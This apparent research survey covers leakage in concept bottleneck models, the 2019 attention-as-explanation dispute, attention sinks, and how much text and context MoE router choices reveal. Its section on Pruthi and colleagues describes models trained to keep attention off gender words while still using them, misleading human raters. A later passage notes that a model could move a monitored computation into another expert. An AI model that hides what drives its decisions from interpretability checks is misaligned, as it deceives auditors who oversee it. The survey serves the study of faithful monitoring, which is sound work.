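Accuracy detects leakage only when researchers know how accurate the true concepts alone could be. The measure from *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection* is more general. With ĉ for the soft concepts, c for the hard ones and y for the answer, it is

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

In the parity task, c is the same for every image and the label y is evenly split, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. Predicting such a label with 69% accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about it, so at least that much leaked. In the task with three numbers, the signs of the numbers x and y leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label on average, and joint training leaked nearly all of that missing information.

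This measure concerns the task. Leakage from one concept into another's value, or *inter-concept leakage*, has its own condition:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

The signs of x, y and z are independent, so the right side is zero. The 0.64 and 0.66 in the first row of the table are leakage of this kind.

For real data, Makonnen and colleagues, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), estimate the task measure with two classifiers. One predicts y from c alone and the other from both c and ĉ, and the difference between their average log losses estimates the leakage. They tested this on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 levels of leakage that they set. The estimate fell as the true leakage fell in nearly every configuration. It was generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, which they think may be because a narrower bottleneck encourages more leakage. A few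 estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be. The method therefore seems more reliable for ranking models by leakage than for measuring how many bits one model leaks.

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo also locate the leakage. They first fit a decision tree that uses only hard concepts, then let each final group of examples split further on a soft value. Any new split must use leaked information. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a group holds 50 images of a 6 and 50 of an 8. Splitting it on "probability of *thick* above 0.8" gives one group with 45 sixes and 5 eights, and another with 5 sixes and 45 eights. The uncertainty about the digit drops from 1 bit to 0.47, so the split reveals 0.53 bits of leakage through that concept in that group.

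A drawback of the conditional measure is that it also counts genuine uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which every example of one class came from a region where nobody could tell whether the concept was present, so a concept value near 0.5 identified the class. Soft values gave 99.7% accuracy and hard ones 51.9%, even though a value of 0.5 correctly represented the uncertainty about the concept.

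To keep the uncertainty but remove the leakage, they ran the concept network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each result to yes or no, and used the share of yes results as the concept value. Accuracy stayed at 95.2% on the dataset with uncertain concepts and was 50.2% on the parity task, which is chance level. When they averaged the unrounded outputs of the same runs instead, the leakage returned, and accuracy on the parity task was 64.9%.

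### Hard concepts and side channels

Rounding the concept values removed all the hidden information in the parity task, but not in the experiment with random planes. Rounding can also destroy information people would want to keep, as it did in the dataset with uncertain concepts, and it lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe this trade-off in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training the label predictor on concept probabilities instead of true concept labels makes it more accurate, but corrupts the concepts and makes them harder for users to correct. They attribute the problem partly to insufficient concept lists. Their remedy includes a *side channel* that gives the label predictor information the named concepts leave out. Ragkousis and Parbhoo accept that such channels reduce leakage, but object that their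 contents are hard to interpret and may still overlap with the named concepts.

Another remedy is to make the concepts uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with *concept whitening*, which assigns concepts to separate directions inside the network and removes the correlations between those directions. They could still predict each concept from the representation of any other. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

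### The dispute over benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A concept list is complete if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known, that is, if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. Real lists rarely meet this condition, so a model without leakage must be less accurate than it could be. On this view, it is more sensible to control where the extra information goes.

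He calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation can be split into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ, such that

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript −i means all concepts other than i. The first condition requires the remainders together to contain all the useful information that the concept list misses. The second requires concept i's contribution to the answer to come from the part a user can change, not from a copy elsewhere.

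To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective, the task error when the true values replace all the model's concept values. With an ideal label predictor, the lowest possible value of this term is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the term only by putting more useful information into the remainders. This derivation assumes that corrections already change the right part of the representation. To support that assumption, the paper relies on experiments and on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

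The main experiments use photographs of 200 bird species and a concept list cut from 112 entries to 22. In the model with the least leakage, the label predictor was trained on true concept labels. A hybrid model has 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts. Giving the hybrid the true concepts did not improve its answers after ordinary joint training, but it did after training with the extra term. Before any correction, the hybrid trained with the extra term identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the low-leakage model, although the two predicted the concepts about equally well (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939). The hybrid's improvement after correction refutes the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model impossible to correct.

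Leakage can still do so, and it matters where the leaked information is stored. In a test on animals that used 9 of 85 attributes, jointly trained models that held each concept in a single number became less accurate as users corrected the concepts, even with the extra training term. A correction overwrites the number and everything hidden in it. In the biopsy example, a doctor who changed the tumour grade from 0.84 to 1 would erase the model's only sign that the cancer had spread.

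Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the label predictors use the concepts. For each species, he took the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, the hybrid and the low-leakage model shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two low-leakage models with different random starts (4.45). Without the extra training term, only 2.01 matched.

This is decent evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a similar way, but weak evidence that it relies mainly on them. An input's contribution is its weight times its value. Concept values stay between 0 and 1, while the 500 other values have no such limit, and many small contributions can add up. Those other values must matter a good deal, because the hybrid's 26-point lead depends on information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

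Critics of leakage, among them Havasi and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues, argue that a user who sees only the concepts can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts causes this problem in any model, leaky or not. This reply conflates two kinds of explanation. An incomplete list of hard concepts can't explain why a bird *is* a particular species, but it fully explains why the model *answered* as it did, since anyone with the concepts and the label predictor can recompute the answer. In a leaky model, the concepts no longer fully explain the answer. His stronger argument is that a partial explanation from an accurate model may be more useful than a full explanation from one that is wrong half the time. That may be enough for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but not for an auditor, who needs to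 know whether something outside the list determined the answer.

### From concept bottlenecks to gates

The geometry applies almost unchanged to gates. Because router scores are linear, the gate weights preserve some information about how far a token lies from the boundary between experts, whatever the router learned. The random planes suggest that hard choices can also accumulate information across layers, because each layer's router divides related vectors differently.

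The measures need more adaptation, since a router usually has no labelled target to serve as the true concept. The task measure becomes I(B; g | S) if the expert choice S replaces the hard concepts, the gate weights g replace the soft concepts, and some behaviour B replaces the answer. Two classifiers could estimate this as before. Inter-concept leakage is undefined for a router until somebody labels the experts, and the result would then depend on how good the labels were.

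The accuracy test does not transfer to MoE models at all. So much information bypasses the router that good answers are unsurprising even when the router is uninformative. The hybrid bird model is more similar to an MoE model, and with ordinary training its predictions hardly responded to its own concepts.

Changing a route also differs from correcting a concept, because it applies a different function to the same token vector, whereas correcting a concept changes the information that the next stage receives.

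## Experiments on attention weights and the dispute over them

Attention weights are more like gate weights than concept values are, because a network multiplies vectors by them and adds up the results. Researchers had treated attention weights as explanations for years before several 2019 papers tested that interpretation, mostly on small text classifiers.

A typical classifier of that time has an encoder, which turns each word t into a vector h_t, and an attention layer, which gives each vector a score. A softmax turns the scores into the weights α_t. For a yes-or-no task, the prediction is

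$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where θ is a learned vector and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and took the darkest words to be the reasons for the prediction.

The formula gives two reasons for doubt. The weight α_t is only one factor in a word's contribution, and the other, θ · h_t, doesn't appear in the heatmap. Different weights can also give the same total. Suppose θ · h_t is −3 for "dull", −3 for "slow" and 0 for "film". Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of −2.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The prediction is the same, but the first heatmap highlights "dull" and the second highlights "slow".

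### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) looked for these problems in trained models. Their tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from any other word.

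They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes with the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Ranges in the table cover the two classes.

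| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leaving words out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple encoder processes each word separately, and its weights agree with the gradients much better than the BiLSTM's do. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weaker agreement by mixing information from different words before the attention layer weighs them. A weight on "waste" then applies to a vector that may contain information from half the review.

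Most words in a long text are irrelevant, and a random order among them would lower τ. Jain and Wallace point out that this noise should affect every comparison. Yet the average τ between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings was more than 0.2 higher than the average τ between either ranking and attention. They concede that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

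Their second experiment kept the trained model and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even for texts in which one word had a very high weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, it came close to the maximum. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive with either set.

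Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in their notes are almost enough to diagnose them, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

### Removing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors that the attention layer receives, regardless of how the encoder had mixed information from the input words into them. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. To test a vector's importance, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to one and reran the final classification layer.

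In the main models, which attended to whole sentences, removing the top sentence had more effect than removing a random one. On the Yahoo questions, removing the top sentence changed the decision when removing the random one did not in 8.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Part of the reason is probably that several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic.

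They then removed items in order of weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the decision's gradient with respect to each weight. In the formula above, that gradient is proportional to θ · h_t, the factor missing from the heatmap. For ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ordering items by the gradient multiplied by the weight, which comes closest to each word's actual contribution, often worked slightly better.

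Here too, the results depended on how far the encoder mixed words together. Models whose encoders combined only neighbouring words changed their decisions after far fewer removals than models with recurrent encoders did. In models with no encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. This is a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", and probably closer to what both sets of results support.

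### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the component that normally computes them. No trained model had produced those weights, so nobody would have been shown them as an explanation. For a film review of average length in the data, the model combines 179 weights, one per word, into a single number, so alternative weights should be expected to exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a heatmap can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so nobody could tell how unusual their alternative weights were.

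Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training models that gave every word the same weight. They scored these with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On two of the news tasks, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so finding other weights that also work there shows very little. They dropped those tasks. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Retraining with different random starts also gave quite different attention on the notes of patients *without* diabetes, which makes the alternatives found there less impressive.

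They then trained whole models to match an ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than choosing new attention weights for each text, but it worked. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906 and the ordinary model 0.902, though their attention weights diverged by 0.405 on average. So the most natural objection to Jain and Wallace, that no real model would behave this way, is wrong for at least some tasks.

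Their last test used attention weights to guide a much simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should improve the simpler model's performance. The table compares guide weights from an ordinary model with those from a model trained to attend differently, and also gives the second model's own score.

| Task | Simple model, ordinary weights | Simple model, altered weights | Altered model itself |
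|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| Diabetes | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
| Anaemia | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |

On three of the four tasks, the altered weights were bad guides. The exception was anaemia, where the altered model's attention had stayed closer to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter, and it is good evidence. The last column also supports the less comfortable conclusion that good weights in one model don't guarantee good weights in another, even if both make the same predictions. On film reviews, the altered model performed as well as an ordinary one, although its weights emphasized words that were much less useful to a simple model. It must have obtained the information some other way, probably through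 the mixing in its BiLSTM.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. A *plausible* explanation is a believable account of how the model could have reached its answer. Several can coexist, and the way to test one is to ask people. Jain and Wallace wanted a *faithful* explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, by that standard, it is a problem if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, and they warn researchers against expecting attention to provide a single faithful account. An auditor monitoring a model needs a faithful explanation, and on whether attention provides one, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

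### Models trained to look elsewhere

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether someone could exploit the gap by training models to put little attention on chosen words that a task depends on while still doing the task. In one task, the models decided whether a short biography described a physician or a surgeon. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the chosen words were those that reveal gender. In another, the models identified a person's gender from pronouns. A third task attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to a film review, and the chosen words were the whole review. In the last, the models predicted university admissions from reference letters, and the chosen words were the applicant's rank and percentile.

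| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy (attention on the words) | Accuracy after penalty (attention on the words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.2% (under 0.001%) |
| Film review, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
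| Reference letters, BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% (4.9%) | 74.2% (under 0.01%) |

The attention figures for BERT, an early transformer, are for the attention head (one of several sets of weights computed in parallel) that put the most weight on the words. In the first three rows, attention on the words fell almost to zero, and performance dropped by at most 0.6 points. The BiLSTM for film reviews lost 16 points. The one for reference letters did no better than a model that wasn't given the ranks, so it may have stopped using them. In English–German translation, attention on the matching source word fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

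Three graduate students then judged occupation predictions from the heatmaps, with 50 examples for each kind of attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with manipulated attention, although the manipulated model relied on gender too. They rated how well the highlighted words captured the real factors at 3.00 out of 4 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for manipulated attention. Attention from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the influence of gender, but it usually fell on a single uninformative word, and the students rated it 1.00. Three people are a very small sample, but their answers hardly differed, and it isn't surprising that readers don't suspect gender bias when no gender words are highlighted.

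The information still reached the output in several ways. In the BiLSTM, it passed to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the model still identified over 99% of the genders correctly. A model without an encoder can't pass information between words in this way, and it got about 50% with those weights at zero. It had learned to make the pronouns' vectors longer instead. Its attention on them had dropped from 99.2% to 0.8%, so the vectors would have had to become about 124 times as long to contribute as much as before. A smaller increase could be enough to decide the answer, since the other words carry little information about gender. The workarounds also varied with the random initialisation. On translation-like tasks, some models attended one or two positions away from the right word, and others put all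 their attention on the first position.

All of these models were trained to mislead. They show that attention weights can fail to reflect what a model uses, and that gradient descent produces this mismatch when the objective rewards it. These results don't establish how often the mismatch arises in ordinary training.

### Attention in current language models

These models were small. Most had a single attention layer, whereas current language models have dozens, each with many heads. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly treat raw attention weights as unreliable explanations that may still contain useful evidence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), for example, uses the weights of individual heads to predict the effect of removing an earlier token, on the grounds that some heads matter more than others. Removing the token and running the model again measures its influence directly,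 but this takes a separate run for each token. Actual removals therefore serve as the test of the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga complains, however, that people still treat attention weights as causal explanations.

The clearest problem in current models is the *attention sink*, a token that receives a very large share of the attention but carries little meaning. It is typically the first token of the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between its high attention and low contribution. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the vector a head takes from the sink is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than those it takes from other tokens.

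A short vector can still have an effect. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some sinks do have long vectors, which can dominate a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that sink vectors point against those of meaningful tokens. When the experimenters set the sink's vector to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the outputs of heads with weak signals moved towards the direction of the ordinary tokens. The sink had apparently been cancelling noise, an effect that heatmaps don't show.

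Sinks also turn attention into a gate in the strict sense. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this by treating the sink's vector v₀ as zero. If A_j is the weight on token j, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \ge 1} A_j v_j = (1 - A_0)\sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{A_j}{1 - A_0}\,v_j$$

The sum on the right is an ordinary weighted average over the other tokens, scaled by 1 − A₀. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink scales that average down to a tenth. A reader of the heatmap would conclude that the first token mattered most, when the head was mostly switched off.

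Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Some researchers think these tokens help a model keep track of context. Attention to them rose by 16% to 24%, but two models didn't improve significantly, a third got slightly better at short distances and worse at long ones, and the largest got worse, though in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through what their vectors contain, regardless of how much attention they receive. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens and applied it to every head alike, which could disturb some heads while helping others.

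They also argue that how fast attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. Their main comparison suggests the opposite. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B, and OPT, which kept more of its attention, retrieved the right name in 84% of trials against LLaMA's 58.5%. The better evidence for their view is that both models improved at retrieval as distance grew and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

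### Which lessons apply to gates

A gate weight, like an attention weight, doesn't show the length of the vector it multiplies. In the toy layer of the first section, expert 1 has a weight of 0.73 and an output of length 2.24, so it contributes 1.63. Expert 2 contributes 0.27 × 2.83, or 0.76. If expert 2's output were three times as long, it would contribute more than expert 1 at the same weights. Anyone with access to the model can easily fix this by recording the product of weight and length instead of the weight alone. Even the product doesn't show whether two contributions cancel each other, as with the sinks.

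The classifiers of 2019 had no residual path around the attention layer, yet the BiLSTM got over 99% of the genders right with no attention on the pronouns, because the encoder had already copied the information elsewhere. In a transformer, both attention layers and MoE layers have a residual path beside them. Earlier attention layers have mixed context into the token's vector before an MoE router reads it, and the residual stream also carries that vector past the router. A low router weight on the "expert for gender" would therefore be even weaker evidence that the model ignored gender than a low attention weight was in the BiLSTM.

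The easy supply of equivalent settings is where the comparison is weakest. On the hospital notes, the classifiers combined about 2,000 weights on average into one number. In gpt-oss-20b, four gate weights combine four vectors of 2,880 numbers each. A change Δg in the weights leaves the layer's output exactly the same only if

$$\sum_{i \in S} \Delta g_i\,E_i(h) = 0$$

Unless the four outputs are linearly dependent, the only solution is to leave the gate weights unchanged. Later layers may still ignore most of the difference, so many gate settings could lead to the same answer, but researchers have to establish that by altering the gate weights in trained models. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to those experiments too. Forcing the gates to values that the router would never produce tests the model's sensitivity more than it tests whether the router's actual values explain the model's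 behaviour. Their check with equal weights is also easy to apply to gates. If a model works just as well with all its gate weights equal, there is little point in interpreting their exact values.

The largest difference between a hard router and attention is that the router decides which parameters run, while attention applies the same parameters to every token and only changes how much of each result it uses. Jain and Wallace hoped that hard attention, which selects a few inputs and drops the rest, would be more transparent, since the selected inputs must then be responsible for the output. This is partly right for experts. A model can make up for a small weight with a long vector, but not for a weight of zero, so the workaround used by the model without an encoder fails for experts that the router rejects. The BiLSTM's workaround is still possible, because the experts that do run receive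 the whole vector. Routers also allow a workaround that attention doesn't. Because an expert's function is learned, whereas a pronoun is a fixed part of the text, a model trained to avoid the "expert for gender" could learn the same computation in another expert, or in the shared one.

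## Decoding and probing: what information trained routers carry

Nuriyev and Kulp measured how much text a second network could recover from the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b. They ran the model over 100 million tokens of web text, cut into chunks of 32 tokens, and recorded which 4 of the 32 experts each of the 24 layers selected for each token. They did not record the router's scores, the gate weights or the order of the four experts, so each token's record was 96 expert numbers.

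Their first decoder, a three-layer feed-forward network, received one token's entry at a time. It picked the right token from a vocabulary of 201,088 in 63.1% of cases and ranked it in the top ten in 84.3%. The second, a transformer, received the entries for a whole chunk together and got 91.2% of tokens right on text outside its training data. These figures are averages over running text, so common tokens count the most.

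Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced some of the recorded expert numbers with random ones. The decoder became less accurate but still recovered text. The log is probably quite redundant, since it can hold far more than the 17.6 bits needed to identify a token.

The experiment covers only one model and does not test whether a decoder trained on its logs works on another model's. The short chunks may also have made the task easier, since no token had more than 31 others before it. In a long document, the vectors can reflect much more context, which could make individual tokens harder to identify.

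### The measured entropy

Nuriyev and Kulp obtained a tighter limit than the 363-bit ceiling by counting how often each set of four experts occurred at each layer and calculating the entropy from those frequencies. The entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer. A layer that used about 380 of the 35,960 possible sets equally often would have this average entropy.

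The true total is lower still, because adding up the layers counts shared information more than once. For two layers with expert choices S₁ and S₂,

$$H(S_1, S_2) = H(S_1) + H(S_2) - I(S_1; S_2)$$

If the choices at two layers each had 8.6 bits of entropy and the first always determined the second, their entropies would sum to 17.2 bits, but the pair would carry only 8.6. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated this shared information, called mutual information, for every pair of layers. Layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information, while the layers around layer 11 shared less with both the early and the late ones. They use these estimates mainly for rough comparisons, which is sensible because two layers allow about 1.3 billion pairs of expert sets, far more than the number of tokens in the data.

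### Context in the routing

Routing carries some information about context. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, sampled 64 answers to each problem from several MoE models and compared the experts and gate weights at points where the answers contained the same token. At the token that ends an answer, a Qwen model's routing separated ten maths problems, with less than 5% of nearest neighbours coming from a different problem. At the marker that opens the final response in gpt-oss, the routing separated low, medium and high reasoning effort, with less than 1% overlap.

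Part of the separation in the first result might come from the token before the shared one. Chen and colleagues recorded the routing while the model was predicting the shared token, so its latest input was that earlier token, which can vary between answers to different problems. This matters less for the gpt-oss marker, which consists of several fixed tokens.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, tried to identify the kind of reasoning a model was doing. They generated 330 solutions to maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and used GPT-5.5 to label each sentence or clause as one of six types of reasoning, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They then trained *linear probes*, classifiers that only weight and add their inputs, to predict each token's label.

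| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | – | 0.096 |
| Router scores, one layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Router scores, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the six labels. One router's scores contain most of what a linear probe can find in the full vector, and nine routers' scores together contain about as much.

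Phrases like "Let me" can give a label away, so probes were also tested on input embeddings, which are vectors that depend only on the tokens. Over whole segments, probes scored 0.709 with router scores and 0.624 with input embeddings. The router scores therefore contain information beyond the wording, although the wording alone accounts for most of the probe score. A log of expert choices would not include all these scores, but a probe that used only how often four layers selected each expert still reached 0.701 on new solutions from the same dataset and 0.561 on other subjects.

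### Probing the visible and blind parts

Ye and colleagues examined which part of a token's vector holds this kind of information. They used six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and about 2 million tokens of web text. At each layer, they split the vector into its router-visible and router-blind parts and trained probes on each part to predict the top-scoring expert at that layer and the next.

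| Part of the vector | Top expert at this layer | Top expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% mostly confirms that the split works, because the router computes its scores from the visible part. The 67% is more informative because the blind part does not affect the scores directly. To predict the top expert that often, it must contain much of the same information as the visible part.

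Ye and colleagues interpret the right-hand column to mean that the visible part contains "almost no information" about the next choice, and that the experts transform the blind part into the signal for the next router. The claim about the visible part is too strong. Random guessing among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1% to 3% of the time, so 35% accuracy reflects a substantial amount of information. *Beyond the Previous Layer* (Li, Tahara and Sei, 2026) also found that the expert choice at layer 11 of OLMoE, one of the same six models, explained 60% of the variance in the next router's scores. The blind part also has an advantage in the comparison because it has far more dimensions than the visible part.

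The probes also don't show that the experts are responsible for the transformation. The residual stream carries the part of the hidden state that this router can't detect to the next layer regardless of what the experts do, and the next router may be sensitive to it.

The same caution applies to their finding that the blind part is stable. Between neighbouring layers, its cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) mostly settles between 0.75 and 0.90, while the visible part is much less stable. Some of this difference follows from the definitions. Suppose a vector has ten equal coordinates and doesn't change between two layers. If the first router uses only coordinate 1 and the second only coordinate 2, the visible parts have a similarity of 0 and the blind parts have a similarity of 0.89.

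The low similarity suggests that successive routers use different directions, so a log of many layers should cover more of the vector than a log of one. Each router also seems to depend heavily on a few large coordinates. The 2% of coordinates with the largest average size predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for a random 2%.

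Ye and colleagues then probed both parts for a token's language, identity and position in the text. In all six models, this information was mainly in the blind part. The gap between the two parts was largest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained very little of this information, and smaller in the first and last layers.

### Why tokens are recoverable from the choices

A decoder can recover 91% of tokens from expert choices, even though the visible part contains little about the token in the middle layers. A choice cannot contain more about the token than the visible part does, apart from the small effect of the blind part's size through normalisation. The two results are compatible because the decoder used choices from all 24 layers, while Ye and colleagues' probes used one layer at a time.

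The early layers probably supply much of the information. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early open model, found that its routers sent each token to the same expert whatever the context. Routing in newer models depends more on context. In their study of expert specialisation, Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text in gpt-oss-20b. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones.

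In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured this across the layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts. They generated 851 versions of a sorting program and compared the expert choices at corresponding positions. The overlap is the number of experts two choices share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table covers pairs of programs that did not compile to the same code.

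| Layer (of 0–39) | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 34 | 0.483 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

Token identity has its clearest effect in the first layer, but it still has an effect in the middle layers. At layer 20, two occurrences of the same token share about five of their eight experts, and two different tokens share between two and three. Random choices would have an overlap of 0.016. However, corresponding positions in similar programs also have similar contexts, so the token itself may account for less of the overlap than the table suggests.

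Language follows a similar pattern. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models, including gpt-oss-20b, route translated sentences. Routing for other languages generally differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers, and least in the middle ones. The exception was OLMoE, which is trained mainly on English and showed this pattern for only a few languages, such as French and Chinese.

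Routing in the late layers is a less certain source of information. Wang and colleagues found that an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b while the model processed the prompt. But they compared how often each text used each expert overall, so the experts chosen for individual tokens could still have differed.

Nuriyev and Kulp did not train a decoder on a subset of the layers, so their results don't show how much the early layers contribute. The entropies of seven layers, at the average of 8.6 bits each, would add up to 60 bits. The early layers repeat much of the same information, but together they could still hold enough to identify a token.

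Several layers together can also identify the token, even if each contains little information about it. Data from Ye and colleagues support this. They sorted the visible parts into 32 clusters at each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. Ten tokens from such a group included 4.3 different ones on average, which they emphasise is much more varied than the 1.1 for the blind part. But ten tokens drawn at random from multilingual text would rarely repeat so often, so the nine layers together seem to narrow the token down to a few candidates. Some of the repetition may come from how groups were selected, since a group needs ten tokens to be counted and common tokens fill groups more easily.

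Li and colleagues also found that layers complement each other in predicting routing. They measured how much of the variance in a router's scores a probe could explain from earlier expert choices, and how much more it could explain when given several of these choices instead of only the most recent one.

| Model and target layer | Previous layer only | Previous four layers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 12 | 0.599 | 0.647 |
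| JetMoE, layer 12 | 0.209 | 0.352 |
| JetMoE, layer 20 | 0.139 | 0.344 |

JetMoE selects 2 of only 8 experts, which allows 28 sets, so older choices unsurprisingly add a lot of information to a single choice. Small neural networks gained about as much from the older choices as linear probes did, so the improvement was not just due to the weakness of linear probes. These experiments test predictions of routing scores, not tokens, so they support the combination explanation only indirectly.

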